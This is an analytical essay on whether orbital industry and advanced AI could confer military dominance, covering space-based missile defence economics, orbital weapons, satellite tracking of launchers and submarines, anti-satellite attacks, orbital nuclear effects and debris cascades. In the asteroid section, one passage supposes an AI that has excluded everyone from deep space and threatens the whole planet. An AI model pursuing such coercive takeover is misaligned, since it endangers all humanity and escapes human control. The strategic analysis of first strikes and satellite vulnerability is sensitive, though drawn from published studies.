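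If automated factories cut the cost a hundredfold, deployment would cost $69 billion and replacements about $14 billion a year. The United States spends roughly $880 billion a year on defence, so cost would no longer prevent deployment. The scaling is rough because missiles scattered across a huge country would be within reach of different interceptors, which would lower the total, while covering Russia's northern bases would raise it.

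Cheap launch alone would save very little. In the budget office's estimate, launch makes up less than 5% of the cost at $500 per kilogram, so nearly all the saving would have to come from making the interceptors more cheaply. Factories on Earth could do that just as well as factories on the Moon.

Once the interceptors were cheap, launch costs would matter again. A hundredfold cost reduction would leave $220,000 to build and launch each satellite, or about $310 per kilogram for a 715 kg satellite. A space industry could help by supplying propellant and metal parts made from lunar material, while the sensors and chips came from Earth.

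The whole constellation would be heavy but feasible to build. Its 312,000 satellites would weigh between 190,000 and 940,000 tonnes in total, based on the range of 600 to 3,000 kg per satellite used in studies collected by the Arms Control Association. An industry that began on the Moon with 1,000 tonnes of machines would reach that mass after eight to ten doublings, long before it rivalled industry on Earth.

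### The rival's missiles get cheaper too

A rival could expand its force beyond 400 missiles. In the budget office's design, each additional missile in a salvo requires another 780 satellites, at a cost of about $17 billion. Lamb and colleagues put the price of an additional missile at about $20 million, so the defender would have to spend roughly 860 times as much as the attacker. If automation made missiles and interceptors cheaper by the same factor, this ratio would not change.

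If the leader's costs fell a hundredfold and its rival's did not, the leader would still have to spend almost nine times as much as the rival. A much richer leader might be willing to do that. If both had the same technology and devoted the same share of their industry to the contest, the leader's industry would have to be about 860 times as large as the rival's. That is nearly ten doublings, so a two-year lead would be enough only if industry doubled about every two and a half months.

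The rival could also launch rockets with no warheads. An automated defence that fires within seconds may not be able to tell them from real missiles. Lair and colleagues imagine China regularly launching research rockets that look like the first stage of a missile, to use up the interceptors over time. The rival could also fire its silo missiles first, then launch mobile ones through the gap this leaves in the constellation.

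### Missiles that burn faster

The cheapest way to counter boost-phase defence may be to shorten the boost phase. The physicist Richard Garwin replied to Canavan and Teller that a missile about 5% heavier could finish its burn in only 100 seconds. A panel advising the Reagan administration was reportedly told that 60 seconds was possible if the missile carried up to 20% less payload.

Based on the times in the table, the constellation would have to grow from 312,000 satellites to about 1.25 million if missiles burned for 100 seconds instead of 170. This would still be affordable after a hundredfold fall in cost, at about $275 billion. For missiles that burned for 60 seconds, the same calculation gives 6.8 million satellites and a cost of $1.5 trillion.

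If the missile's motors burned for only 60 seconds, however, adding satellites would not help. The motors would probably stop below about 100 km, while the interceptors orbit at 300 km or more. Even an interceptor directly overhead would have to descend 200 km in 30 seconds, but at 4 km/s it could cover only 120 km, and less because it would first have to accelerate. The defender would need much faster interceptors or much lower orbits, where satellites fall out of orbit within days or weeks.

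Lasers are the most plausible way around this problem, because their beams arrive almost instantly. Lamb and colleagues cite an earlier finding that a 3-megawatt laser could disable a solid-fuel missile about 300 km away by holding its beam on it for 5 to 20 seconds. A laser like that in orbit could barely reach a missile directly below it. Lamb and colleagues report wide agreement that lasers able to destroy long-range missiles in the boost phase will not be feasible within 15 years.

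A large space industry could give lasers bigger mirrors and far more power, and transformative AI might solve the remaining engineering problems sooner. Rivals could respond by spinning their missiles or adding heat shields. No published calculation for lasers is as detailed as those for interceptors, so lasers are the largest uncertainty in the case for an effective shield.

A rival can also give each warhead its own small rocket, so that a hit after the missile's main motors stop destroys only one warhead. On most missiles with several warheads, a single vehicle carries them all at that stage and releases them one by one, so one hit can destroy several. Russia tested separate rockets in 2017.

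### Shooting at everything in midcourse

The defender could instead wait for the midcourse phase. In Defense One's *Space-based interceptors make even less sense now*, two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimate that interceptors would then have perhaps 15 minutes to reach their targets. By the formula, about nine interceptors in orbit would keep one within reach of each target. But every decoy that the defender couldn't tell from a warhead would count as another target.

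Suppose that 400 missiles each released five warheads and 45 decoys. Shooting once at each of the 20,000 objects would take about 180,000 interceptors, fewer than the boost-phase constellation above. A leader with abundant industry could build that many without having to tell warheads from decoys.

The rival could respond by packing more balloons into each missile. With 500 objects per missile, the defender would need 1.8 million interceptors. A balloon can weigh less than a kilogram, while nine of Wright's 4 km/s interceptor satellites would weigh more than six tonnes. Carrying many small interceptors on one rocket would reduce the defender's disadvantage. Sensors that could distinguish warheads from balloons would also help, although the rival could hide each warhead inside a balloon.

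### Ways round the shield

A nuclear weapon doesn't have to travel through space. Cruise missiles fly like small aircraft, usually at low altitude. Lamb and colleagues also list underwater drones and short-range missiles fired from ships near the American coast. An interceptor in orbit cannot stop a nuclear weapon that arrives by sea.

Space-based interceptors that cover every latitude up to 45° also cover long-range missiles launched from submarines at those latitudes. But Russian submarines can launch from the Barents Sea, at about 70° north, and extending the constellation that far would take about a third more satellites. Submarines can also fire missiles on a low, flat path that gets the warheads to the target sooner.

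Glide weapons ride a rocket towards space and then steer through the upper atmosphere. They are vulnerable while the rocket burns, so the budget office's satellites should be able to engage them then too. After release, their path is harder to predict than an ordinary warhead's.

A leader with a large industry on Earth could build separate defences against aircraft, ships and underwater drones. Almost all of them would have to work, because the rival could still threaten an attack by any route left open.

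Near-perfect performance would be hard to achieve even in space. A shield that stopped 99% of 400 missiles would let through four, carrying about 20 warheads at five per missile. If each shot had a 90% chance of hitting and misses were independent, firing twice at each missile would stop 99% of them. But the misses might well not be independent, because one software fault, or one trick that fooled every sensor, could make thousands of interceptors fail together. No test short of war could reproduce an attack by 400 missiles.

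### A shield after a first strike

A weaker shield could look much more useful to a government that planned to strike first. After a counterforce attack, which aims to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they can be used, the shield would face only the surviving missiles. These might be launched in small groups because the attack had damaged communications. Strategists call this a "ragged retaliation", and Lamb and Grego include it among the smaller attacks that some experts want American defences to handle.

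Suppose the rival had 400 missiles with five warheads each, and the leader had only the budget office's 7,800 satellites. If the rival launched everything at once, the shield could engage ten missiles and the other 390 would get through. If a first strike destroyed 95% of the force, 20 missiles would remain. If the rival launched those in two groups of ten, several minutes apart, the shield could engage all 20. If each shot had an 80% chance of hitting and the shield fired two at each missile, both would miss 4% of the time. An average of four warheads would then get through, compared with 100 without the shield.

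Leaders who believed that war was coming anyway might see a great difference between four nuclear explosions and 100. The rival has to consider that possibility even if those leaders do not intend to attack. It may decide to launch its missiles at the first sign of an attack, so that a first strike would hit empty silos. That would make the shield much less useful and a false alarm much more dangerous.

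The American government describes Golden Dome's purpose differently. Marc Berkowitz, a senior Pentagon official, told the Senate that it would protect the country's ability to retaliate. The same interceptors could serve either purpose, and a rival cannot reliably know which one a future president will choose. Lamb and colleagues point out that a missile shield gives decisive protection only when nearly perfect, but rivals react to it immediately.

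A leader's ability to command its rivals would depend heavily on how many of their weapons survived its first strike. A Russian submarine can launch 16 missiles carrying about 100 warheads. If one submarine survived and fired all its missiles together, they would exceed the capacity of a shield built to stop ten.

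## Attack and surveillance from orbit

Besides supplying a shield, a space industry might help its owner carry out a first strike, either by dropping weapons from orbit or by finding launchers and submarines so that ordinary missiles could hit them. The owner could also use weapons in orbit to threaten cities. Russia, China and the United States can already threaten cities with missiles and aircraft on Earth, so orbital weapons would give them more power only by doing something those cannot.

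### Falling projectiles

An object in orbit moves so fast that it can do damage without an explosive. At 8 km/s, a kilogram carries 32 megajoules of kinetic energy, about 7.6 times the energy of a kilogram of TNT. Ten tonnes would carry as much energy as 76 tonnes of TNT, but would lose some of it to the air on the way down. A fairly ordinary nuclear warhead releases as much energy as 100,000 tonnes of TNT. Matching that would take about 13,000 tonnes of projectiles, which is more than the mass of all active satellites.

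According to *Space Weapons Earth Wars* (Preston, Johnson and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Air Force by the research organisation RAND, such a projectile has to come down almost vertically to keep its speed and accuracy. Keeping one in position over a target would take a great many weapons in low orbits, but only about six in higher orbits. From a higher orbit, the projectile would arrive two to three hours after the attack began, compared with about half an hour for a long-range missile. Putting each projectile into orbit and bringing it down would also take about as much effort as launching a large intercontinental missile.

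The projectile could penetrate a few metres, enough to destroy a missile silo or a large ship, and would be very hard to stop. Preston and colleagues still thought the United States had little use for it, because American forces could already destroy the same targets. A country without a global navy and air force would gain more. Preston and colleagues thought India or China could build a few dozen projectiles, enough to threaten American aircraft carriers.

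Projectiles made of Moon rock would be cheaper but would take days to arrive, long enough for a nuclear-armed rival to launch its whole arsenal. They would reach Earth at about 11 km/s, so 1,000 tonnes of rock would carry roughly the energy of the Hiroshima bomb. An attacker could use this threat against a country without nuclear weapons, but the attacker's missiles could probably do the same job sooner.

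### Lasers

A laser beam spreads with distance, as a microwave beam does. Its spot is about 2.44λR/D across, where λ is the wavelength, R the distance and D the width of the mirror. Infrared light with a wavelength of one micrometre, sent from a mirror 10 metres wide, makes a spot about 24 cm across at 1,000 km. From geostationary orbit, the spot is almost 9 metres across and the light is about 1,300 times less intense.

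Even a narrow beam delivers little energy by military standards. A 3-megawatt laser of the kind studied for missile defence emits 60 megajoules in 20 seconds, about the energy in 14 kg of TNT. That might damage an aircraft but would do little to a concrete silo. Thick cloud would protect anything on the ground. Preston and colleagues considered boost-phase missile defence the only task for which such lasers were uniquely suited.

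*Arming the Heavens*, a 2007 study by the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, an American think tank, roughly estimated the cost of a space laser that could attack targets on the ground at $128 billion to $196 billion (Defense Daily, *But Some Systems Might Be Cost-Effective For Limited Missions*). According to SpaceNews, the study found that for most purposes weapons based on Earth would be about as capable and more cost-effective.

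The chemical lasers that Preston and colleagues studied would have used a small satellite's weight in fuel to destroy each missile. Solar power could replace that fuel, but it would not help the beam penetrate cloud.

### Redirected asteroids

The astronomers Carl Sagan and Steven Ostro raised Deudney's worry about steering asteroids towards Earth as early as 1994. Large natural impacts are very rare, so they thought that building a deflection system too early might create a greater danger than the asteroids. A rocky asteroid 100 metres across weighs about 1.3 million tonnes. If it hit Earth at 20 km/s, it would release energy equivalent to about 60 megatons of TNT, more than the largest nuclear bomb ever tested.

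An asteroid would be a poor weapon because it is hard to aim. In 2022 NASA's DART spacecraft struck an asteroid about 150 metres wide and changed its speed by less than 3 millimetres per second. An error of 1% in that change would shift the asteroid's position by about 10 km after ten years. The attacker would have to keep correcting the asteroid's course for years while other countries watched through telescopes. A rival with similar spacecraft could push it off course, and would only have to make it miss the Earth, whereas the attacker would have to hit a particular country. An asteroid so large that aim hardly mattered would ruin harvests everywhere, including the attacker's.

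These objections are weaker against an AI that needed nothing from Earth and had already kept everyone else out of deep space. It could threaten the whole planet without risking anything it valued, and nobody else could reach the asteroid to deflect it. Any owner with people on Earth would do better with nuclear missiles, which are faster and far more accurate.

### Finding mobile missiles

To disarm a rival, an attacker has to know where all the rival's weapons are. The Belfer Center's *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017) summarises an influential article on this problem, "The New Era of Counterforce", by the political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press. They argue that computers have weakened the two main ways of protecting nuclear weapons, hardening them against attack and hiding them. Cuts to nuclear arsenals since the Cold War have also left attackers with fewer targets.

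Lieber and Press estimate that in 1985 a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo, and a modern one has about a 90% chance. If the attacker fired two modern warheads at each of 200 silos and misses were independent, about two silos would survive. A space industry would add little to this ability, since silos don't move and their positions are known.

Satellites can watch mobile launchers in Russia and China, where aircraft can't patrol in peacetime and where air defences would threaten them in a war. But Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that ordinary cameras in orbit need daylight and fairly clear skies, which occur together about 30% of the time over land. They checked a year of weather at four American submarine and bomber bases and found that a satellite could have seen all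 four at once less than 1% of the time.

Infrared cameras can pick out a warm engine at night, but thick cloud blocks them too. Radar works at night and through cloud. One radar mode builds up a detailed image as the satellite moves, and another detects moving vehicles by a slight shift in the frequency of the echo.

Small satellites have made radar imaging from orbit cheaper to start using, but not much cheaper per square kilometre. Fetter and Sankaran cite a 2007 Congressional Budget Office study, which estimated that imaging an area 75% of the time at one-metre resolution would take 88 satellites at roughly $1 billion each. The Finnish company ICEYE now builds 85 kg radar satellites that cost $5 million to $10 million, but each can survey only about a hundredth as much ground per orbit. Matching one of the large satellites would therefore still cost $500 million to $1 billion.

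Automation could change this. A fleet of 8,800 small satellites could survey as much ground as the 88 large ones. It would cost $44 billion to $88 billion at today's prices, and less than $1 billion if prices fell a hundredfold. The fleet would weigh about 750 tonnes, so eight Starship flights could carry it if the satellites fitted. The leader would need cheap satellites and plenty of launches, but no mines or factories beyond Earth.

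AI would then have to sort through far more images than people could check. Suppose a rival has 200 launchers on roads that also carry 500,000 lorries. Software that recognises 99% of the launchers and mistakes one lorry in a thousand for a launcher would flag 198 launchers and 500 lorries. Continuous coverage would remove many of these mistakes, because the software could follow each launcher from its base instead of searching the whole country for it.

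The software might also fail without anyone realising. Fetter and Sankaran describe a US Air Force missile-recognition programme that performed badly in 2021 when the viewing angle and number of missiles changed. It was right about 25% of the time while reporting a success rate of 90%. AI has improved enormously since then, but a rival could save its best disguises for a war, and the software would have no examples of them to learn from.

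### Hitting a launcher that moves

A launcher driving at 60 km/h covers 30 km during the half-hour flight of a long-range missile. An attacker could destroy everywhere the launcher might have gone, but Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen nuclear warheads if the launcher had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could leave the road. Attacking 200 launchers with three dozen warheads each would take 7,200 warheads, nearly twice the American stockpile.

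Sending a missile new instructions in flight would save warheads. The United States has avoided this for its nuclear missiles because an enemy might interfere with the signal. Today's ballistic warheads also can't manoeuvre once the missile releases them, about ten minutes after launch.

Conventional guided weapons based in orbit might be more useful than falling projectiles. Preston and colleagues estimated that these weapons could reach the area of a target 10 to 20 minutes after release and then attack even a moving vehicle. Keeping one weapon within ten minutes of a target would require about six in orbit, so attacking 200 launchers at once would require about 1,200. Submarine missiles can reach targets near a coast just as quickly, but not targets deep inside Siberia. The orbital weapons would also produce no fallout, and the rival would find them harder to detect leaving orbit than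 missiles leaving the ground.

These advantages depend on tracking targets well. Preston and colleagues concluded that mobile launchers and submarines would be as safe from space weapons as from ballistic missiles, but that holds only while the launchers can hide.

### Why submarines are harder to find

Radar barely penetrates seawater, so a radar satellite has to look for the disturbance a submarine makes on the surface. A fast submarine near the surface raises waves of 10 to 20 centimetres. Fetter and Sankaran think radar focused on a small area might detect these waves, but the operator must already know where to look. When radar scans wide areas, its resolution is about ten times worse. A submarine moving at 5 knots, 100 metres down, would make no detectable surface waves.

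Pimpale, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, is more optimistic about the search. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) proposes adding satellites with lidar, which measures distance with pulses of light. In clear weather, some kinds of lidar could detect even a motionless submarine up to 200 metres down. But clear ocean water absorbs or scatters roughly 3% of blue-green light per metre, and coastal water is much murkier. Even in clear water, a pulse that travelled 200 metres down and back would keep only about six millionths of its strength, before counting how little light the submarine reflected.

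Pimpale accepts that satellites would sight submarines only occasionally and that underwater drones would have to track them continuously. Those drones could be built in ordinary factories, so a lead in space would help much less against submarines than against launchers on land.

Lieber and Press point out that during parts of the Cold War the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine on patrol, so submarines are not inherently invulnerable. Snyder and Pelopidas (2019), in *New Era or New Error?*, reply that Lieber and Press gave no valid technical reason to think American submarines were becoming vulnerable. Both points can be correct, because an old, noisy submarine is far easier to follow than a quiet one.

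### Could AI make a disarming strike affordable?

Pimpale's broader argument is that AI could make a disarming strike more affordable. Such a strike has to deal with silos, mobile launchers and submarines at almost the same time, which has always cost too much. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could make military hardware about ten times cheaper to develop and build. For example, a sensor that satellites use to find their orientation can cost more than $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand dollars. Most of the difference pays for engineering and testing, which AI might do.

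In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale equates a decisive strategic advantage with the ability to disarm every other state at once without suffering unacceptable damage. The possibility of such a strike is the strongest reason to think satellites could help a state dominate the world. But the strike would depend on a lead in AI, and factories on Earth could build everything it requires.

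The speed of change would matter as much as the technology. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that deterrence has survived partly because weapons improved slowly enough for rivals to adapt. If the United States had suddenly acquired a modern missile force in the mid-1950s, it might have been tempted to attack before the Soviet Union had missile submarines. A leader that put thousands of radar satellites into orbit within months could face a similar temptation.

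An attacker would still face great uncertainty. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, describes the view that even a vulnerable arsenal deters well, because an attacker must fear that a few weapons might survive. But a country could also lose faith in its submarines before anyone had shown they could be found. John Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general, warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that AI able to locate submarines reliably could erode confidence in retaliation.

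### What the defender can do

The cheapest defence is to confuse the satellites. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union worked on a missile launcher that looked like an ordinary lorry. According to Fetter and Sankaran, nobody could have told it apart from the hundreds of thousands of real lorries on Soviet roads, even with the sharpest satellite images. A defender could also jam the satellites' radar or cover its launchers with radar-absorbing material. It could send orders by cable and set up hundreds of false radio transmitters for each real one. *AI and ISR* cites experiments in which a patch on a car's roof hid the car from image-recognition software.

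A defender can make an attacker waste weapons by moving missiles among many shelters. In 1979 President Carter approved a plan to move 200 American missiles among 4,600 shelters, so that an attacker would have to hit every shelter, but the United States never built the system. Today a defender would have to move decoys as well as missiles, or satellites might see which shelters were occupied. Tunnels with several exits would make the missiles even harder to track.

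A defender can also build more weapons. The Pentagon expects China to have 1,500 warheads by 2035, according to Schneider, Sokolski and colleagues (2026) in *Defense Dossier*. Pimpale warns that a country behind in AI might pay more for each new silo than the leader would pay to counter it. Decoys are better value because a false launcher needs no missile or warhead.

These defences suit large countries best. Russia and China have long road networks, missile submarines and enough money for thousands of decoys. North Korea has far fewer resources and much less room to hide its launchers. Lieber and Press expect the strongest powers to be able to keep their forces secure while weaker ones struggle, so a leader in orbit might be able to disarm North Korea long before it could disarm Russia or China.

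## Whether orbital industry survives attack

Satellites that stop missiles or track launchers are useful in a war only if they keep working after it starts. Similarly, the owner of power stations or data centres in orbit loses its leverage if a rival can destroy them.

### Why spacecraft are easy to hit

A few radar or telescope sightings are enough to predict where a satellite will be for days ahead, and orbit offers nothing to hide behind. A satellite can dodge by a few kilometres, but it can't easily go somewhere else. Turning its orbit through an angle θ takes a change in speed of

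Δv = 2v sin(θ/2),

where v is its orbital speed. At 7.6 km/s, a turn of 10 degrees takes 1.3 km/s, more than half of what it takes to escape the Moon. Most satellites in low orbit carry far too little propellant for that.

Objects on crossing low orbits typically collide at about 10 km/s. At that speed, an aluminium ball 1 cm across has about 70 kilojoules of kinetic energy, as much as a family car moving at 35 km/h. A weapon therefore needs no explosive and only has to be in its target's path.

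Spacecraft also depend on ground control stations, antennas and launch sites, which missiles, drones or saboteurs can reach. Garretson (2026), in *Resilience from Above*, warns that an enemy could attack America's two main launch sites as well as its satellites, leaving the country unable to launch replacements.

### The weapons and who has them

Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) covers 13 countries that are developing ways to attack satellites. Breaking Defense (2026) lists the United States, Russia and China as having the largest arsenals.

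| Weapon | What it does | Who has tested or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Missile from the ground | Smashes one satellite and leaves debris | The United States, China, India and Russia have each destroyed a satellite of their own |
| Co-orbital craft | Approaches a satellite to inspect, ram or shoot it | The Soviet Union had one in service from 1978 to 1993; Russian and Chinese satellites now practise close approaches |
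| Laser | Dazzles or damages a satellite's cameras | Russia has fielded a ground-based laser called Peresvet |
| Jamming | Drowns out a signal while the jammer is on | Russia, Iran and others use it widely |
| Cyberattack | Disables satellites, control stations or users' equipment | Russia, against Viasat in 2022 |
| Nuclear explosion | Damages satellites over a vast area | The United States and the Soviet Union, in tests up to 1962 |

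According to Secure World Foundation, armed forces have so far used only the non-destructive methods in war. The attack on Viasat, an American satellite company, shows why these methods appeal. On the morning of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, hackers broke into the company's ground network and sent commands that wiped the memory of tens of thousands of modems. The satellite kept working, but about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany lost their remote monitoring. Viasat shipped nearly 30,000 replacement modems.

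Weapons that work in orbit have been harder to build. *Taking LEO Off the Board* (Stein 2026), a study of Russian thinking about anti-satellite war, describes a Soviet test platform for an orbital laser, launched in May 1987. The platform turned through 360 degrees instead of 180, so it fired its engine in the wrong direction and burned up over the Pacific.

### One missile against thousands of satellites

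Soviet planners had only a small number of American satellites to attack, and each cost far more than the weapon that would destroy it. In a constellation of thousands, each satellite can cost less than the weapon. The United States destroyed a failed spy satellite with an SM-3 interceptor in 2008, and the newest version of that missile costs up to about $28 million. If a 600 kg communications satellite costs $2 million to build and launch, the attacker spends 14 times as much as the owner loses. At that price, destroying half of Starlink's 11,177 satellites would take about 5,600 missiles and $156 billion, even if none missed.

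The owner would also replace its losses. SpaceX launches about 2,100 tonnes a year, enough for 3,500 satellites of this size if it carried nothing else. At that rate, an attacker would have to destroy nearly ten a day to stop the fleet from growing.

Other targets are more worth attacking. The Congressional Budget Office puts the cost of missile-defence satellites at $22 million each, nearly as much as the missile that would destroy one. Forethought's figures for orbital data centres imply that one of SpaceX's planned 120-kilowatt computing satellites would cost about $4 million if launch cost $100 per kilogram. NASA's 5,900-tonne power station would cost roughly $90 billion to build and launch, and as much again to replace. A single hit might destroy only part of it, but the owner could hardly treat the station as expendable.

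Debris would also improve the attacker's odds. If each of 300 hits produced 500 large fragments, low orbit would gain 150,000 pieces, about three times the number of objects over 10 cm there now. The missiles would cost $8.4 billion. Most of the damage would come from later collisions.

A software fault can also affect a whole fleet at once, because its satellites are nearly identical. In July 2025 a failure in Starlink's own software cut off users around the world for about two and a half hours. A hacker who could cause such a failure and make it permanent could disable the network without missiles.

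### A nuclear explosion in orbit

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb about 400 km above Johnston Atoll, in a test called Starfish Prime. It disrupted radio and electricity in Hawaii, some 1,400 km away. Over the following months, radiation from the blast disabled roughly a third of the two dozen or so satellites then in low orbit. It also damaged the communications satellite Telstar 1, launched the day after the test.

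Most of the damage came from electrons given off by the bomb's radioactive remains. The Earth's magnetic field can trap these electrons in a belt around the planet. Each time a satellite passes through the belt, its electronics absorb a little more radiation.

*Effects of a Nuclear Detonation in Low Earth Orbit* (Petersen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) models a one-megaton explosion 500 km above the South Atlantic. X-rays immediately disable 383 of 13,306 satellites, or 2.9%. If satellites fail at a radiation dose of 40 kilorads, electrons trapped in Earth's magnetic field raise the losses to 25% after one day, 78% after three and 98% after a week. If satellites can tolerate three times that dose, 97% still fail within 15 days.

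A bomb with a tenth of the explosive power also works, but more slowly, disabling 90% of the satellites in one to three months. A 10-kiloton bomb, somewhat smaller than the one dropped on Hiroshima, disables 92% within a year if satellites fail at 40 kilorads of radiation, but only 19% if they fail at 120. No lasting belt forms after explosions over parts of the Indian Ocean and Indonesia, because the electrons drift down into the atmosphere.

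Garretson and Harrison (2026), in *Understanding the Threat of Nuclear Weapons in Space*, estimate that about 2,200 satellites are at high risk of immediate loss. Their figure is much higher than Petersen and colleagues' because it includes every satellite in direct view of the explosion, not only those that receive enough X-rays to fail. Both groups expect most of the fleet to fail within a week.

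The attack would cost far less than replacing the satellites it could disable. Leaving aside the price of the warhead, the attacker would spend $20 million, the figure Lamb and colleagues give for an additional long-range missile. That missile could disable about 13,000 satellites, which at $2 million each would cost $26 billion to replace, or 1,300 times as much as the missile.

A nuclear explosion could also open a hole in a missile shield. Its X-rays would immediately disable ordinary satellites within about 2,400 km, while electrons would take days to disable the interceptors. Interceptors from outside that area would need about four minutes to come within reach of a missile field at its centre. By then, a modern solid-fuel missile would have burned out, since it burns for less than three minutes. However, hardened interceptors might survive closer in, and the explosion could damage power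 grids and electronics in the attacker's own country.

### Russia's suspected weapon

In 2024 the US government said that Russia was developing a nuclear weapon for use against satellites. Russia denied planning to put nuclear weapons in space, but vetoed a United Nations resolution reaffirming the ban on placing them in orbit.

The allegations became more specific in November 2026, when the US Defense Intelligence Agency described a Russian satellite under development that would carry a nuclear weapon (David 2026, *Russia is developing a nuclear space weapon, US intelligence report finds*). Three days later, German news organisations reported that Western intelligence services had warned of a possible launch by the end of the year.

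Jeffrey Lewis (2026), in *Russia May launch Sputnik-S in December*, examined the German reports. They say that Russia has stored a complete nuclear-armed satellite, Sputnik-S, near Moscow for several years and could launch it within 60 days. Some of the reports say that Russia "could" launch it and others say that Russia apparently plans to, so Lewis could not tell how confident the intelligence services were.

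The Russian embassy in Berlin called the reports unfounded, and German officials would not confirm them (Cook 2026, *Is Russia about to launch a nuclear armed satellite?*). Pavel Podvig, an independent expert on Russian nuclear forces, called the evidence "extremely thin" in an interview for Cole's *What Happens if Russia Detonates a Nuclear Weapon In Space?* He also doubted that keeping a bomb in orbit was the best way to carry out such an attack.

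A missile could do the same job, but a bomb in orbit could serve as a standing threat. In a war game that Garretson and Harrison describe, Russia announces that it has a nuclear weapon in orbit and makes demands. The players, who included former senior American officials, called the weapon a "low-cost, asymmetric deterrent". They also feared that Russia would be tempted to use it before anyone could disable it.

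### When debris makes more debris

Collisions in orbit create fragments, which can cause further collisions. Whether the number of fragments grows or shrinks depends on how quickly they appear and how quickly they fall back to Earth. In a simple model of one band of altitude,

dF/dt = s + (cN − 1/τ)F,

where F is the number of fragments, N the number of intact satellites and s the number of fragments that launches, explosions and weapons tests add each year. The average fragment stays up for τ years, and c measures how many new fragments it creates a year for each satellite in the band. If cN is larger than 1/τ, the fragments multiply even when s is zero. The critical number of satellites is therefore 1/(cτ). *Orbital Debris in Earth Orbit* (2026) derives a more detailed version of the same condition, which also allows for spacecraft that remove debris.

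Debris lasts longer at higher altitudes because the air that slows fragments until they fall is thinner there. At 400 km, most fragments come down within about a year. At 500 to 600 km they can take several years, and at 800 km a century or more. If fragments last five years in one band and 150 in a higher one, the higher band can hold only a thirtieth as many satellites before debris starts to multiply.

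Debris from a destroyed satellite stays in orbit longer at higher altitudes. In a weapons test in January 2007, China destroyed a weather satellite at about 860 km, creating more than 3,000 fragments large enough to track. Russia's test in November 2021 created more than 1,500, according to Arms Control Today's *Russia’s Anti-Satellite Weapons* (2022), but at about 480 km, so most have already fallen. Secure World Foundation counts 6,904 catalogued fragments from all anti-satellite tests. Of these, 2,773 are still in orbit, most of them probably from the Chinese test.

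Parts of low orbit may already be past the critical number. *Critical Number of Spacecraft in Low Earth Orbit*, by Lewis and Kessler, cites a model based on the 1999 satellite population that identified unstable regions near 900 and 1,400 km. Petersen and colleagues cite an assessment of the March 2025 population that found the conditions for runaway debris growth across much of the region from 520 to 1,000 km. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) expects debris to keep increasing even if nobody launches anything more.

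The critical number isn't a sharp boundary, however. *Stochastic Dynamics of Low Earth Orbit Near Full Capacity* (2026) shows that a run of bad luck can start a runaway when an orbit is nearly full. *Averting `Gravity'* (2026) models another danger, that operators can avoid a smaller share of close approaches as fragments multiply.

A true runaway chain of collisions might take a century. Garretson and Harrison describe a nuclear explosion setting off a chain in which two collisions become four and four become eight. Petersen and colleagues instead expect about 20 collisions in the first two years and 26 over ten years, compared with 12 over ten years without the explosion. Collisions increase quickly at first because disabled satellites can no longer dodge, but the rate falls as drag removes many of them.

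Their model leaves out impacts by fragments smaller than 10 cm, but Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* (2025) attributes more than 95% of mission-ending collisions to pieces between 1 mm and 1 cm across, which are too small to track. The result also depends on solar activity, which heats and expands the upper atmosphere. If the atmosphere stayed as thin as it is in the Sun's quiet years, the model would give 477 collisions in ten years instead of 26.

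A large space industry would greatly increase the danger, because the number of possible collisions grows with the square of the number of satellites. In the model, about 13,000 satellites that can't dodge have a collision every four days. A million satellites of the same size at the same altitudes would have one roughly every minute. SpaceX has permission to launch that many, and its computing satellites would be much larger. This estimate assumes randomly mixed orbits. An orderly fleet might have fewer collisions at first, but it would become less orderly as its dead satellites drifted. The slow growth of debris expected for today's fleet is therefore weak evidence that a much bigger one would be safe.

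An owner might even cause a cascade of collisions itself. Forethought thinks a cascade is more likely than not within ten years of an industrial explosion if either operators ignore the rules on disposal and avoidance or clean-up doesn't greatly improve. A cascade would mainly destroy satellites rather than block travel farther out, since a rocket leaving Earth crosses the crowded region in minutes.

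### Shielding, spares and higher orbits

Replacing satellites quickly is a good defense against missiles, but after a nuclear explosion the replacements would be exposed to the same radiation. Garretson and Harrison estimate that launching them would be unsafe for at least a year, and that building and launching most military replacements would take two years. Engineers are experimenting with very-low-frequency radio waves that push trapped electrons down into the atmosphere. Garretson thinks these might shorten the wait to several months, but no country has a working system.

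Radiation-hardened satellites would last longer. In the South Atlantic case, half the fleet receives 40 kilorads within 1.9 days. At that rate, electronics built to withstand 1,000 kilorads, the highest military standard Petersen and colleagues mention, would last about seven weeks, or longer because the belt would weaken over time. AI chips are far less resistant to radiation. Google tested one of its own up to about 15 kilorads, a dose the same satellites would receive in roughly 17 hours.

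In the model, the shielding is 2 mm of aluminium, which weighs 5.4 kg per square metre. Ten millimetres would stop most of the electrons but weigh 27 kg per square metre. An owner with cheap launch or lunar metal could afford to put that much around the electronics. It couldn't put metal over the solar panels, which would need thicker glass instead.

A higher orbit would avoid much of the danger from an explosion in low orbit. Garretson suggests the altitude of the GPS satellites, about 20,200 km. But a signal sent from there spreads over about 1,350 times as much area as one from 550 km, so satellites need much larger antennas or more power. Garretson thinks robots in orbit could assemble an antenna 500 metres wide from 40 to 100 tonnes of material, since it would never have to withstand a launch. An enemy could also explode a bomb at the higher altitude, but would need a larger rocket to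 do so.

### Factories on the Moon

Industry on the Moon would be much harder to destroy. A spacecraft normally takes about three days to get there, so the owner would have time to detect an attack and respond. Near-Earth asteroids can take months to reach. The attacker would also need a rocket that could almost escape the Earth's gravity, and few countries have many of those.

Nuclear weapons would also do less damage on the Moon. It has no air to carry a blast wave, and no global magnetic field to trap electrons in the kind of radiation belt that does most of the harm in low Earth orbit. A few metres of soil would protect machinery from X-rays. Solar panels would remain exposed, but only on the side of the Moon facing the explosion. A warhead that landed on a factory would still destroy it, and factories can't move, so the owner would need several sites far apart.

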